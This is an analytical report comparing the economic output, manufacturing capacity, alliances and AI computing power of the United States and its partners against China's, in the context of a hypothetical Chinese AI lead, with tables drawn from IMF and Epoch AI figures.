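# The combined economic, computing and military weight of the United States and its partners against China

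## The question and the states being counted

The United States, its military allies and the countries that cooperate with them have a larger combined economy than China and spend more on defense. Strategists usually add up these states' resources to judge whether the coalition could deter a war in Asia or withstand Chinese trade pressure. They now also have reason to ask whether those resources would be enough to keep China from using a lead in artificial intelligence (AI) to control other countries, if it gained one.

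China would have an AI lead if its best AI, or its use of AI, were months or years ahead of everyone else's. Other states would offset that lead if they stopped China from using it to gain control over them, whether by catching up, by withholding things China needs or by outweighing it. The question is hypothetical, because China does not hold such a lead. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, put the best US systems at least several months ahead of China's in May.

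### How a lead could become dominance

The first worry is that Chinese AI developers could overtake American ones. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls China the country most likely to do so. The main obstacle is compute, the processing capacity of the chips that developers use to train and run AI models. Running a model for millions of users, or for an army, also takes chips, so compute limits both how good a country's AI is and how much of it the country can use.

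The lead would then have to make China richer or militarily stronger. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an openly speculative essay from a research group that studies advanced AI, describes how a lead could make a country richer. Today a company that reinvests its profits can buy more machines but cannot manufacture more workers. If AI and robots could do all work, output would buy labor that produced more output, and growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. The essay models this with the formula Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is starting output, t is time and k is a constant. Under that formula, an economy twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. If two countries start at 100 and 50, the larger one reaches 300 by the time the smaller one reaches 75.

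Most economists expect nothing so dramatic, as the essay concedes, but the Industrial Revolution is a milder precedent. The industrializing countries pulled away from the rest, and Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold in that period, according to Forethought's figures. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) examines whether AI could repeat that divergence.

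Anthropic argues that a state whose AI became better at choosing targets, finding software flaws or coordinating drone swarms could field the improvement within weeks. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes this in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Ding found that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and that it did so mostly through communications, transport and logistics. His historical work covers more than ten technologies, which is better evidence than Anthropic's, but none of those technologies could help design its own successor. Ding grants that AI might differ in this respect but still expects armies and companies to need years to reorganize around it. If that is right, a Chinese lead of a few months would matter much less, because rivals would have time to copy the technology before China made full use of it.

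For the lead to end in dominance, other states would also have to be unable to respond, and Amodei thinks they might be. Drones can fight drones, and cyberdefense can improve along with cyberattack, but he thinks only a state with comparable AI could keep up in either. He also doubts that nuclear weapons would be enough to prevent dominance, because powerful AI might learn to find missile submarines or blind the satellites that warn of a launch. Each generation of AI can also help build the next, so the lead might grow.

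The main question is whether the lead would widen. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, Tobias Sytsma (2026) modeled two competing economies and tracked the gaps between them in AI quality, AI use and hardware. Thousands of simulations produced two kinds of outcome. In one, imitation and slow investment eroded the lead. In the other, profits from AI paid for more hardware, wider use improved the models, and a modest lead grew into extreme dominance, sometimes without self-improving AI. The simulations show that both outcomes are possible but not which is more likely, because that depends on quantities nobody has yet measured well, and the model assumes that AI can completely replace human labor.

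The reply to this worry is that China would not face other states one at a time. Countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc, so in Forethought's model a country with a quarter of world output cannot outgrow the other three quarters if they trade among themselves. It would need to start with more than half. The model assumes that everyone gets the new AI at the same time. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* objects that even a small country could outgrow everyone with a head start of years, or perhaps months, so long as nobody attacked or blockaded it. Whether a coalition is large enough therefore depends on how long a head start its rival has.

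### The allied-scale argument

Kurt Campbell and Rush Doshi, who both worked on Asia policy in the Biden administration, have made the best-known case for counting the coalition as one. Their essay appeared in Foreign Affairs in April 2025, and the magazine's podcast presented it that month as *Why America Shouldn’t Underestimate Chinese Power* (2025). They call the goal allied scale, meaning capacity that the United States and its partners pool to match China's size. They argue that size decides long rivalries between states of similar productivity, and that the United States is now smaller than China.

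China's economy is smaller than the American one at market exchange rates, but Doshi writes in *Balancing a Bigger China* that it is 25 to 30 percent larger at purchasing power parity (PPP). PPP adjusts for differences in prices. A mile of road costs less in China, for example, so the same number of dollars builds more road there. In an interview with Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast, Doshi defended PPP by arguing that governments pay local prices for infrastructure, weapons and staff. PPP works less well for goods China has to import, such as foreign chip-making machines, because what China pays for them depends on the exchange rate.

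China also has about twice the manufacturing capacity of the United States. Some of the other ratios are rough. Campbell and Doshi put China's shipbuilding capacity at more than 230 times that of the United States in The Salt Lake Tribune's *America alone can't match China. With allies, it just might* (2025). A year later Doshi used a figure of roughly 500, according to Stanford FSI's *To Counter China's Scale, the U.S. Must Build Allied Scale* (2026). Doshi told Schneider that the ratio for warships alone is only about three.

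Their historical case is Britain, which industrialized first and for a while dominated the world from a small island. Then Germany, the United States and Russia learned British methods and applied them to bigger populations. Their large home markets let them drive down costs and undercut British goods in third countries. Between 1870 and 1910 Britain's share of world manufacturing fell by half, and by 1910 American mills made four or five times as much steel as British ones. The historian John Seeley had warned in 1883 that Britain could decline as Florence had when Europe's large nation-states outgrew it. He hoped Britain would unite with its settler colonies in a single state, but it never did. Doshi places the United States today closer to Britain's position in 1900 than to its own in 1945. The American share of manufacturing has also halved, in about 20 years compared with Britain's 40.

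Britain's lead faded because larger countries copied its advances. A Chinese AI lead would belong to a country with four times the American population, so no single rich state could overtake China as the United States overtook Britain, though a group of states could. The rule about size also holds only when rivals are about equally productive, which they would not be if China had a large AI lead. The rule would soon apply again if the coalition could copy Chinese advances within a year or two, but Campbell and Doshi's argument would be much weaker if the gap kept growing.

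Campbell and Doshi argue that the United States regains the advantage when its partners are included, with a combined GDP more than twice China's at PPP, for instance. Scholars of international relations call this kind of response balancing, in which a state adds to its own strength or joins with others to check a stronger one. Campbell and Doshi want to balance China and think containing it is impossible. Amodei is more ambitious and hopes that democracies predominant in AI could contain autocracies as well as defend themselves.

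Past alliances give the idea some support. The historian Phillips O'Brien points out in *Could Allies Decide the Future of the Indo-Pacific?* that stronger alliances beat Napoleon and, twice, Germany. But they failed to prevent the wars with Germany, whose leaders went to war in 1914 and 1939 because they doubted that the states opposing them would act together, or in time. A coalition may not be able to overcome an AI lead if it acts late, since Sytsma finds that a follower gains far more by acting while the gap is small. Doshi accepts that the states have not pooled their strength, and called the coalition's advantage "entirely theoretical" in a speech reported by Stanford FSI.

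### The Pacific group, the treaty allies and the broad coalition

The coalition's weight depends on which states belong to it, and no treaty defines its membership. Three groupings, each containing the one before, cover the range of possible memberships.

| Grouping | Members | Tie to Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Pacific group | United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia | Defense treaties with Australia (1951), South Korea (1953) and Japan (1960) |
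| Treaty allies | The Pacific group, Canada and the European members of NATO, including Britain | For the added states, the North Atlantic Treaty (1949) |
| Broad coalition | The treaty allies, the remaining EU states, India and Taiwan | For the added states, no treaty that obliges the United States to defend them |

NATO's members promise to treat an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all, but that promise does not cover Taiwan. In the Pacific, each ally has its own arrangement with the United States, and O'Brien stresses that these arrangements do not commit the allies to fight for each other. All of these treaties concern armed attack, and none requires a government to withhold chips from China or share an AI model with a partner.

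The EU states outside NATO (Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta) add little weight, but India and Taiwan add a great deal. The coalition needs Taiwan's chip factories, and Taiwan is also the place China is most likely to attack. The United States ended its defense treaty with Taiwan after recognizing the government in Beijing in 1979. An American law from that year provides for arms sales to the island but leaves open whether American troops would fight for it. India's policy is to avoid alliances. It belongs to the Quad, a forum with the United States, Japan and Australia, but after President Trump put high tariffs on Indian goods in 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi visited China for the first time in seven years. India also adds more output at PPP than any other partner, so the largest totals depend on one of the least committed members.

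Doshi's slightly different list of partners includes Mexico and New Zealand but leaves out NATO members outside the EU such as Norway and Turkey. The "treaty allies" do not include the Philippines, although it has a defense treaty with the United States.

### Sums, weakest links and best shots

Adding up the members' resources makes sense only if their joint effort is the sum of their individual efforts. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983) showed in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that efforts can combine in other ways.

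The result of a sum effort depends on the total contributed. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* gives the example of townspeople building a wall around their city, where everyone's work makes the wall stronger. The result of a weakest-link effort depends on the smallest contribution. Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* describes Hirshleifer's example of a low-lying island where each landowner builds a stretch of dyke and the sea comes in over the lowest stretch. The result of a best-shot effort depends only on the largest contribution. *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, in Resources, notes that if an asteroid were on its way to Earth, one country could save everybody by deflecting it.

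A coalition's GDP and military spending are mostly the sums of its members' figures. Japanese output adds to the coalition's weight much as American output does, provided that somebody can direct it to a common purpose. Economists have questioned whether defense adds up even this way. In *Alternative Collective-Goods Models of Military Alliances*, Conybeare, Murdoch and Sandler (1994) devised a test of whether an alliance's defense depends more on its smallest contributor (the "weakest link") or its largest (the "best shot"), and applied it to NATO, the Warsaw Pact and two alliances from before the First World War.

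Withholding chip technology from China works only if every major supplier takes part. Two South Korean firms and one American firm make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need. If one of the three sold freely to China, the other two would lose revenue by refusing to sell and would achieve little. But when a single firm makes a product, its government can cut China off alone.

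Building the most capable model is a best-shot effort, meaning that a group's result depends on its strongest member and not on the sum of its members. Ten countries with last year's models therefore do not match one country with this year's. Compute is partly additive. The chips of several countries add up when each country runs models for its own users, but they help train a better model only if their owners make them available to a single developer.

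These differences affect how much a new member helps. Varian shows that adding contributors makes an effort more reliable if it depends on their combined contributions, but less reliable if it depends on the weakest contributor. Expanding from the Pacific group to the broad coalition raises total GDP but also adds governments that might let technology through to China.

The temptation to leave the work to others also depends on the type of effort. Hirshleifer found it weakest in weakest-link efforts, where a shirker reduces his own protection too, and strongest in best-shot efforts, where everyone can wait for the strongest member to act. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports the same pattern among people playing such games. Even in the weakest-link case, cooperation needs trust. Suppose that each of two players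 gives up 1 to contribute and receives 2 if both do. A player should contribute only if he expects the other to, because contributing alone loses him 1. Chip controls are harder to sustain than cooperation in this game, because a firm that breaks them also gains the Chinese customers that the others turned away.

If China built the best AI model, the coalition would have to rely, at least for a time, on the combined output and forces of many members and on their willingness to keep withholding what China cannot make. The United States can stay ahead in AI models largely through its own companies, but it would need its partners far more if it fell behind.

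## Economic output and industrial capacity

The usual measure of combined output is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all the final goods and services that an economy produces in a year. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast that the United States would produce $32.6 trillion that year and China $21.5 trillion, out of a world total of $128 trillion, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). Those figures use market exchange rates. Purchasing power parity (PPP) values each country's output at American prices, which leaves the American figure unchanged but raises China's to $44.6 trillion, about 36 percent more than the American one.

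### GDP with and without the largest partners

The table adds up the IMF's October forecasts for each grouping. China's figures leave out Hong Kong and Macau, which would add about 2 percent.

| GDP in 2026, trillions of dollars | Market exchange rates | PPP |
|---|---|---|
| **China** | **21.5** | **44.6** |
| United States | 32.6 | 32.6 |
| Japan | 4.3 | 7.3 |
| South Korea | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Australia | 2.1 | 2.1 |
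| **Pacific group** | **41.3** | **45.7** |
| Germany | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| Britain | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| France | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Italy | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Canada | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Spain | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Turkey | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| 24 other European NATO members | 8.4 | 11.9 |
| **Treaty allies** | **72.1** | **87.5** |
| India | 4.1 | 19.2 |
| Taiwan | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| **Broad coalition** | **78.6** | **110.8** |

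The totals come from unrounded figures, so they can differ slightly from the sum of the rows.

At PPP the Pacific group's economy is only about 3 percent larger than China's, so the United States and its main Asian allies could not expect to outproduce China by much on their own. Most of the coalition's margin comes from Europe and India. Doshi's figures of more than twice China's GDP at PPP and, in a speech reported by Stanford FSI, three times at market rates are both a little conservative. His list of partners totals about 2.5 times China's GDP at PPP and 3.6 times at market rates, almost the same as the broad coalition.

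The next table shows how far these ratios depend on the two members whose participation matters most.

| GDP as a multiple of China's | Market exchange rates | PPP |
|---|---|---|
| Pacific group | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Treaty allies | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Broad coalition | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Broad coalition without India | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Broad coalition without the United States | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Broad coalition without either | 1.9 | 1.3 |

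India supplies little of the coalition's total output at market rates but about a sixth at PPP. The United States supplies about 40 percent at market rates and 30 percent at PPP. Without both countries, the coalition's economy would still be larger than China's. But it would be divided among 39 governments, and the largest economy among them, Germany's, is a quarter the size of China's at market rates. Their combined output would matter little unless the governments could agree on how to use it.

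Projected growth shifts the economic balance slightly toward China. In the growth tables that the IMF published with its *Statistical Appendix* (2026) in April, China grows by 4.0 percent in 2027 and 3.3 percent in 2031. The American rates are 2.1 and 1.8 percent, the euro area's are just above 1 percent, and India's stays at 6.5 percent. If growth changed smoothly between those years, the ratio of the broad coalition's GDP to China's at PPP would fall from 2.5 to about 2.4 by 2031, or from 2.1 to about 1.9 without India. A large AI lead could make these projections wrong, but ordinary growth would not reverse the balance in the next five years.

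### When to use market rates and when to use PPP

To calculate PPP, statisticians price similar goods and services in each country and work out the exchange rate at which they would cost the same. The IMF's figures imply that, compared with the United States, a dollar buys about twice as much in China when changed into yuan and nearly five times as much in India when changed into rupees.

PPP is therefore the better guide to what a government can afford at home, such as soldiers' pay and roads, while market rates are better for what it can afford abroad. An Indian company cannot buy a chip from Nvidia, the American company that leads the AI chip market, for a fifth of what an American company pays, so India's ability to import chips depends on its output at market rates ($4.1 trillion) rather than at PPP ($19.2 trillion).

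Many purchases combine inputs bought at local prices with inputs bought at world prices. An AI data center needs land, concrete, electricity and staff, which China buys at Chinese prices, but it also needs chips. If China imports the chips, it pays the world price. If it makes them itself, it pays Chinese wages but still needs some foreign equipment. Converting at PPP therefore overstates how much AI hardware China's economy can support, and converting at market rates probably understates it.

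The IMF also uses both methods. It weights countries by GDP at PPP when it averages their growth rates, and it converts trade and government budgets at market rates before adding them up.

GDP comparisons at market exchange rates also change for reasons that have little to do with production. IMF growth rates imply that China's real output rose by about 30 percent between 2020 and 2025, and American output by about 18 percent. But over the same years China's GDP in dollars fell from 71 percent of the American figure to 64 percent, mainly because prices rose much faster in the United States.

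Japan is a similar case. *IMF：日本GDP明年或降至全球第六* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that the IMF now expects both India and Britain to overtake Japan in 2027. In April, the IMF had expected Britain to do so only in 2029. Japanese media blamed slow growth and the weak yen. Of the two, only slow growth means that Japan is producing less than it might have, though the weak yen makes imported chips and weapons more expensive. The October forecasts in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) assume that real exchange rates stay near their August averages, so a swing in the yen or the yuan would change the market-rate column but barely affect the PPP column.

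PPP has its own weakness because statisticians must decide which Chinese and American products are equivalent, which is easy for rice but hard for hospital care or fighter aircraft. The 36 percent gap between China and the United States is therefore approximate, though it is probably too large for measurement error alone to explain.

### Manufacturing

GDP includes services such as housing, haircuts and legal work as well as manufactured goods. A coalition that had to replace ships, build drones or equip data centers quickly would need factories, and China's share of the world's manufacturing capacity is much larger than its share of world GDP at market exchange rates.

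Economists usually measure manufacturing by value added, which is a factory's sales minus what it pays for materials and parts. China had 27.7 percent of the world total in 2024, according to Cargoson, a logistics software company. The United States had 17.3 percent, the EU 16.2, Japan 5.2, India 2.9 and South Korea 2.5. *China and Russia cement their grip on global manufacturing* (Aris, 2026) gives nearly the same shares for China, the United States and Japan, based on World Bank data.

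The five partners on that list add up to 44 percent, or 1.6 times China's share. Without India they have 41 percent. Without the United States they have less than 27 percent, slightly below China, though including Britain, Canada, Taiwan and Turkey, which are missing from the sum, would probably put the group just ahead. The coalition without the United States is therefore roughly level with China in manufacturing, while its GDP at market rates is twice China's.

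Doshi gives the coalition about half of world manufacturing and China a third. Both shares are higher than in the value-added figures, but the ratio between them is about the same. He may be using gross output, which counts a component again each time a manufacturer sells it as part of a larger product, and so favors a country with long domestic supply chains. In value added at market rates, China makes 1.6 times as much as the United States and less than the next four countries (the United States, Japan, Germany and India) combined. Those figures do not support his two-to-one ratio between China and the United States, or his claim that China's manufacturing capacity exceeds that of the next nine countries combined.

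The trend is less favorable to the coalition than the current shares. In 2005 the same five partners had 64 percent of world manufacturing and China had 9 percent. Over the next 19 years, their advantage shrank from nearly seven to one to less than two to one. Most of the loss occurred outside the United States. According to Cargoson, the EU and Japan each lost about eight percentage points, and the United States lost four and a half. Campbell and Doshi compare American decline with Britain's, but the partners they want to enlist have declined faster than the United States.

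China's economy also depends more on manufacturing, which made up 27 percent of its output in 2023 and just over 10 percent of American output, according to the UN figures in Voronoi's *China Is the World's Manufacturing Superpower*. In an emergency, China would have more engineers, suppliers and production lines to redirect. The coalition would have more income but would need time to turn it into factories. Existing plants would therefore matter more than GDP if a Chinese AI lead produced a crisis within a year, but GDP would matter more over a decade.

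### Ships, electricity and robots

Value added in dollars can understate how much Chinese factories make, because many Chinese goods sell for less. China's manufacturing value added fell from $4.9 trillion in 2021 to $4.7 trillion in 2024, according to World Bank figures on TheGlobalEconomy.com's page *China*, although the volume of its industrial production grew in those years. China's lead is larger when output is measured in tons and units. Doshi writes that China produces 13 times as much steel as the United States, 20 times as much cement and three times as many cars.

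China's lead over the United States is largest in shipbuilding, at several hundred to one, partly because the United States builds very few merchant ships. South Korea and Japan build most of the ships that China does not, so China's lead over the whole coalition would be less than ten to one. Doshi says Japanese and South Korean shipbuilders are two to three times as productive as American ones and wants them to help rebuild American yards. That would take years, and meanwhile most of the coalition's shipbuilding would remain within range of Chinese missiles.

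China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. The EU, India and Japan together generate more than the United States does, so the broad coalition generates at least as much as China. But coalition members cannot combine their electricity the way they can combine their steel. Spare power in Norway cannot run a data center in Virginia, and training one very large model would require the power in one place or a few. Members could pool electricity only indirectly, by putting data centers where there is spare power and letting one another use them.

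China installs half of the world's new industrial robots, so a coalition of every other country could at best match it. China's share is even larger in several newer industries, and no coalition could have the larger share of any of them today. By Doshi's figures, China makes two-thirds of the world's electric vehicles, three-quarters of its batteries, 80 percent of its consumer drones and 90 percent of its solar panels and refined critical minerals. Batteries and small drones have obvious military uses. Robots might matter most of all if AI made them much more capable, because China would have more factories ready to use them.

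### Does GDP measure power?

The political scientist Michael Beckley objects to all such totals, arguing in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that GDP counts what a country produces without deducting what it must spend to feed, police and protect its own people. A poor country with a huge population can therefore have a large GDP but little left over for competing with other states. China, for example, probably had the largest economy in the world when Britain defeated it in the First Opium War of 1839–42.

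Beckley instead multiplies GDP by GDP per head, because output per head roughly indicates how much of a country's output is free for other purposes. He tested this measure on two centuries of wars and disputes between great powers and found that it predicted the outcomes better than GDP and other gross measures.

The formula multiplies GDP by GDP per head, which favors the United States far more than GDP alone does. At market rates, American GDP is 1.5 times China's, and IMF population shares imply that American GDP per head is about 6.2 times China's, so the United States scores more than nine times as high. At PPP, American GDP is 73 percent of China's but American GDP per head is three times China's, so the United States scores about 2.2 times as high.

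| United States = 100 | GDP, market rates | GDP, PPP | Beckley's measure, market rates | Beckley's measure, PPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 66 | 136 | 11 | 46 |
| India | 12 | 59 | 0.4 | 8 |

If Beckley is right, the United States outweighs China without any partners, and Campbell and Doshi's concern is misplaced. Their rule about size assumes that countries are similarly productive, but Chinese output per head is only a third of the American level even at purchasing power parity. They could answer that China's average includes hundreds of millions of poorer people, while its best manufacturers are as productive as any in the world. Doshi accepts that China's productivity has stalled, its population is shrinking and its debts are 300 percent of GDP. But he expects the population decline to have little effect for another 10 to 15 years, and he thinks lending diverted from housing to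 industry has made China more competitive, even though much of the money is wasted.

Deducting costs is sound, but the multiplication is hard to justify. *Bread Before Guns or Butter* (2020), by Therese Anders, Christopher Fariss and Jonathan Markowitz, instead directly subtracts the cost of keeping the population alive. If subsistence costs three dollars a day per person, the deduction is less than 4 percent of China's GDP at PPP and about 8 percent of India's. China would remain well ahead of the United States. This deduction is too small, since a government that let living standards fall to subsistence would probably not last. The right deduction must lie between this one and Beckley's, but nobody has shown exactly where.

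There are also historical exceptions. The Soviet Union was poorer per head than Germany but built more tanks, and China fought a much richer American-led force to a stalemate in Korea. Both governments could hold down consumption and concentrate resources on a few aims, as China's government can today. The measure is also very sensitive to growth because GDP enters the formula twice. If AI doubled Chinese output, China's score would quadruple.

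Beckley designed his measure for single countries, and it gives odd results for a coalition. If the United States, the euro area, Japan, Britain and Canada were one country, its score at PPP would be about 4.2 times China's. Adding India would cut that to about 2.6 times. But India would not weaken a real coalition by joining it, because it would go on paying its own costs.

Adding up the members' separate scores avoids the problem. By that method, India adds about 4 percent to those partners' weight, compared with 25 percent to their GDP at PPP. A good deal of the broad coalition's very large PPP total therefore comes from output that India may need at home.

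## Computing power for AI

Most of the coalition's AI compute is in the United States, while its GDP is spread across many countries. Since 2022 the United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China, and US partners have received little. The exact ratio depends on whether one counts chips by location, owner or user, because a chip in one country can belong to a company from another and serve customers in a third.

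Most of the available figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch measures computing power in H100-equivalents. According to its *AI Chip Owners*, it divides the maximum number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the same figure for Nvidia's H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

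This unit doesn't measure how fast a chip moves data to and from its memory, which matters a great deal when a model works on long texts. By that measure, Nvidia's B200 is almost twice as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910C, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Chips with the same rating can therefore perform differently, and comparisons between American and Chinese hardware are approximate.

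### Location, ownership and use

| What Epoch counts | Period | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute by the country where chips end up | Since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |
| Compute by owner | End of 2025 | 71% (five companies) | Just over 5% | About 24%, including other American owners |
| Compute in known clusters | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | About 10% |

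The figures in the first row, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, are based on customs records. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins processor and memory in one unit, so trade records show where most of them go next. Epoch then adds the chips that China makes for itself. The American share is rising and reached 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026 (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China's share is larger by number of chips, at about 18 percent, than by computing power, because its average AI chip is only a little more than half as powerful as the worldwide average.

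Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone owned about a quarter of the total, and all Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent. Epoch AI estimated these shares from chipmakers' sales, using company disclosures and analysts' research to work out who bought the chips.

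The American figures for location and ownership are close only by coincidence. The five companies own many chips outside the United States, and other companies own chips inside it. Ownership also differs from use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, which Epoch credits to the cloud companies they rent from.

The same difference between location and ownership appears throughout the AI industry. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) links Swiss companies to nine kinds of activity in the AI supply chain, only one of which takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four, but Vietnamese companies are involved in only one. Liu and Turobov warn that neither location nor ownership alone gives a government control. In a crisis, a host government could seize chips on its territory, and the owner's home government could order the company to stop serving the host country,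 so both location and ownership matter to a coalition.

The third method is to list known data centers and add up their capacity. Epoch AI did this for clusters, meaning large groups of linked chips, and found about three-quarters of their capacity in the United States and 15 percent in China. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that a newer Epoch list had more than 60 large sites in July 2026, only three of them in China. But those sites account for about 27 percent of the world's AI compute. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese cluster data as a lower bound on China's capacity because China discloses so little. China's share could still be below 15 percent, since the cluster data also miss American sites.

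Use is the hardest of these to measure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a cluster's location does not show who uses it, because many owners rent out their systems over the internet. None of the percentages in the table includes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### How smuggling changes China's share

Epoch's ownership figure for China also leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent chance that the true number lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

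Epoch reached this figure by combining two estimates. The diversion estimate starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say disappeared from legitimate sales, a total of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for about nine-tenths of these. Employees of the American server maker Supermicro allegedly sold $2.5 billion of hardware to a front company, and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, seems to have imported tens of thousands more chips than its data centers contain. Epoch reduces the total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scales it up, assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling. This gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

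The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China's gray market by the number of chips each sells, and has a median of about 700,000 chips. Averaging the two estimates made the final range narrower than the range of either one, so the result may look more certain than it is.

The detection rate is largely a guess. Epoch uses a range of 10 to 80 percent and bases its central value partly on how often authorities catch tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two earlier estimates, from the Center for a New American Security and ChinaTalk, are similar to Epoch's. But ChinaTalk built on the Center's figure, and Epoch borrowed the Center's method for its resale estimate, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

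Trade records are better evidence because they do not depend on that method. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents, so Malaysia alone could account for more than a quarter of Epoch's median.

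Epoch's median estimate of smuggled compute equals about 3 percent of the world's AI compute. Adding it would raise China's share from about 5 percent to about 8 percent, and Epoch's full range would put that share between 7 and 13 percent. At the upper end, China would have smuggled more compute than it had bought legally or made. Even then, the five American companies would own more than five times as much as China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) compares an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips to one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

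Adding these chips to the 10 percent in the customs figures as well would be a mistake, because those figures may already include some of them. The Malaysian records suggest that Chinese customs officers log some imports that the exporting country does not. Smuggled chips in the trade data could also help explain why China's share is higher by location than by ownership.

### Huawei's Horinger site and Colossus 2

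How much compute a country can bring together in one place matters for training the largest models, but national totals do not show it. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, runs on the company's own Ascend chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch works partly from satellite images, in which blurred fans on the cooling towers show that a building is running.

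Horinger has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This implies that Colossus 2 has nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, about as many as all Chinese companies together had bought legally or made by the end of 2025.

Horinger is growing quickly, from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August. Epoch expects it to reach 141,000 in early 2028, which is still an eighth of Colossus 2's current capacity. The gap between the two sites does not set a firm limit on Chinese models, because China could combine several sites for a large training run, though this would make training somewhat slower and more complex. A Chinese developer relying on Huawei's chips would need more than a dozen sites like Horinger to match Colossus 2.

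### The partners' small share

The United States produces about 40 percent of the broad coalition's GDP at market exchange rates but has more than 80 percent of the coalition's AI compute. It has 72 percent of the world total, and all other countries except China have 18 percent combined, so its share would be 80 percent if they all belonged to the coalition. The share must be higher because the 18 percent includes the Gulf states and Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, which belong to none of the three groupings.

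China holds 10% of AI computing power, and countries other than China and the United States hold 18%. Without the United States, the partners would therefore have at most 1.8 times China's compute. If countries outside the coalition hold 8 of those 18 percentage points, the partners would have the same amount as China. The partners' combined GDP, excluding the United States, is twice China's at market exchange rates.

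No single partner has a large share of AI computing power. Britain, France, Germany and Japan once led in scientific supercomputers, but their share of AI clusters was marginal in 2025, according to both *Trends in AI Supercomputers* and Epoch's cluster list. All countries other than the United States and China together had about 10 percent of the capacity on Epoch's list, so South Korea, India and Australia each had a few percent at most.

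Figures for ordinary servers, the machines that run websites and business software, are less lopsided. A chart in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the Japanese bank, gives these numbers of installed servers:

| Country | Installed servers, millions |
|---|---|
| United States | 33.4 |
| China | 21.2 |
| Britain | 2.7 |
| Germany | 2.5 |
| Japan | 2.2 |
| India | 2.0 |
| France | 1.6 |
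| Canada | 1.2 |

The six partners in the table have more than a third as many servers as the United States, so they know how to build and run data centers, but they have bought far fewer AI chips. China has nearly two-thirds as many servers as the United States but only about a seventh as much AI compute. Export controls and huge spending by American companies probably explain most of the difference.

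The partners also build few notable models. Using Epoch data, MUFG counted 104 notable language models released by American developers in 2025, 62 by Chinese developers, nine from South Korea, two from Britain and six from the rest of Europe. China's total shows that a country can produce many models with modest compute, though the count does not measure how good each country's best model is.

Some partners have plans for much larger sites. Epoch's 2025 list included a 3-gigawatt data center in South Korea for 2028 and a 1-gigawatt one in the Indian state of Gujarat for 2027. France had several projects totaling nearly 2 gigawatts, the largest a campus for up to 500,000 chips. None of the 20 largest planned projects on the list was in Japan, Australia, Germany or Britain. Many of these plans were little more than announcements, and Epoch often had to guess the number of chips from the promised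 power supply.

The Gulf states planned about 7 gigawatts, against just under 6 for the largest projects in South Korea, France and India. A campus in Abu Dhabi was to grow to 5 gigawatts, and two Saudi projects would add another 2. American companies are to help operate the Abu Dhabi campus, which gives Washington some influence over it. But the United Arab Emirates has no obligation to side with the coalition, and the chips would be on its soil. If the Gulf projects go ahead, compute outside the United States and China could grow a great deal without adding much to the coalition's own.

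### Chinese use of data centers abroad

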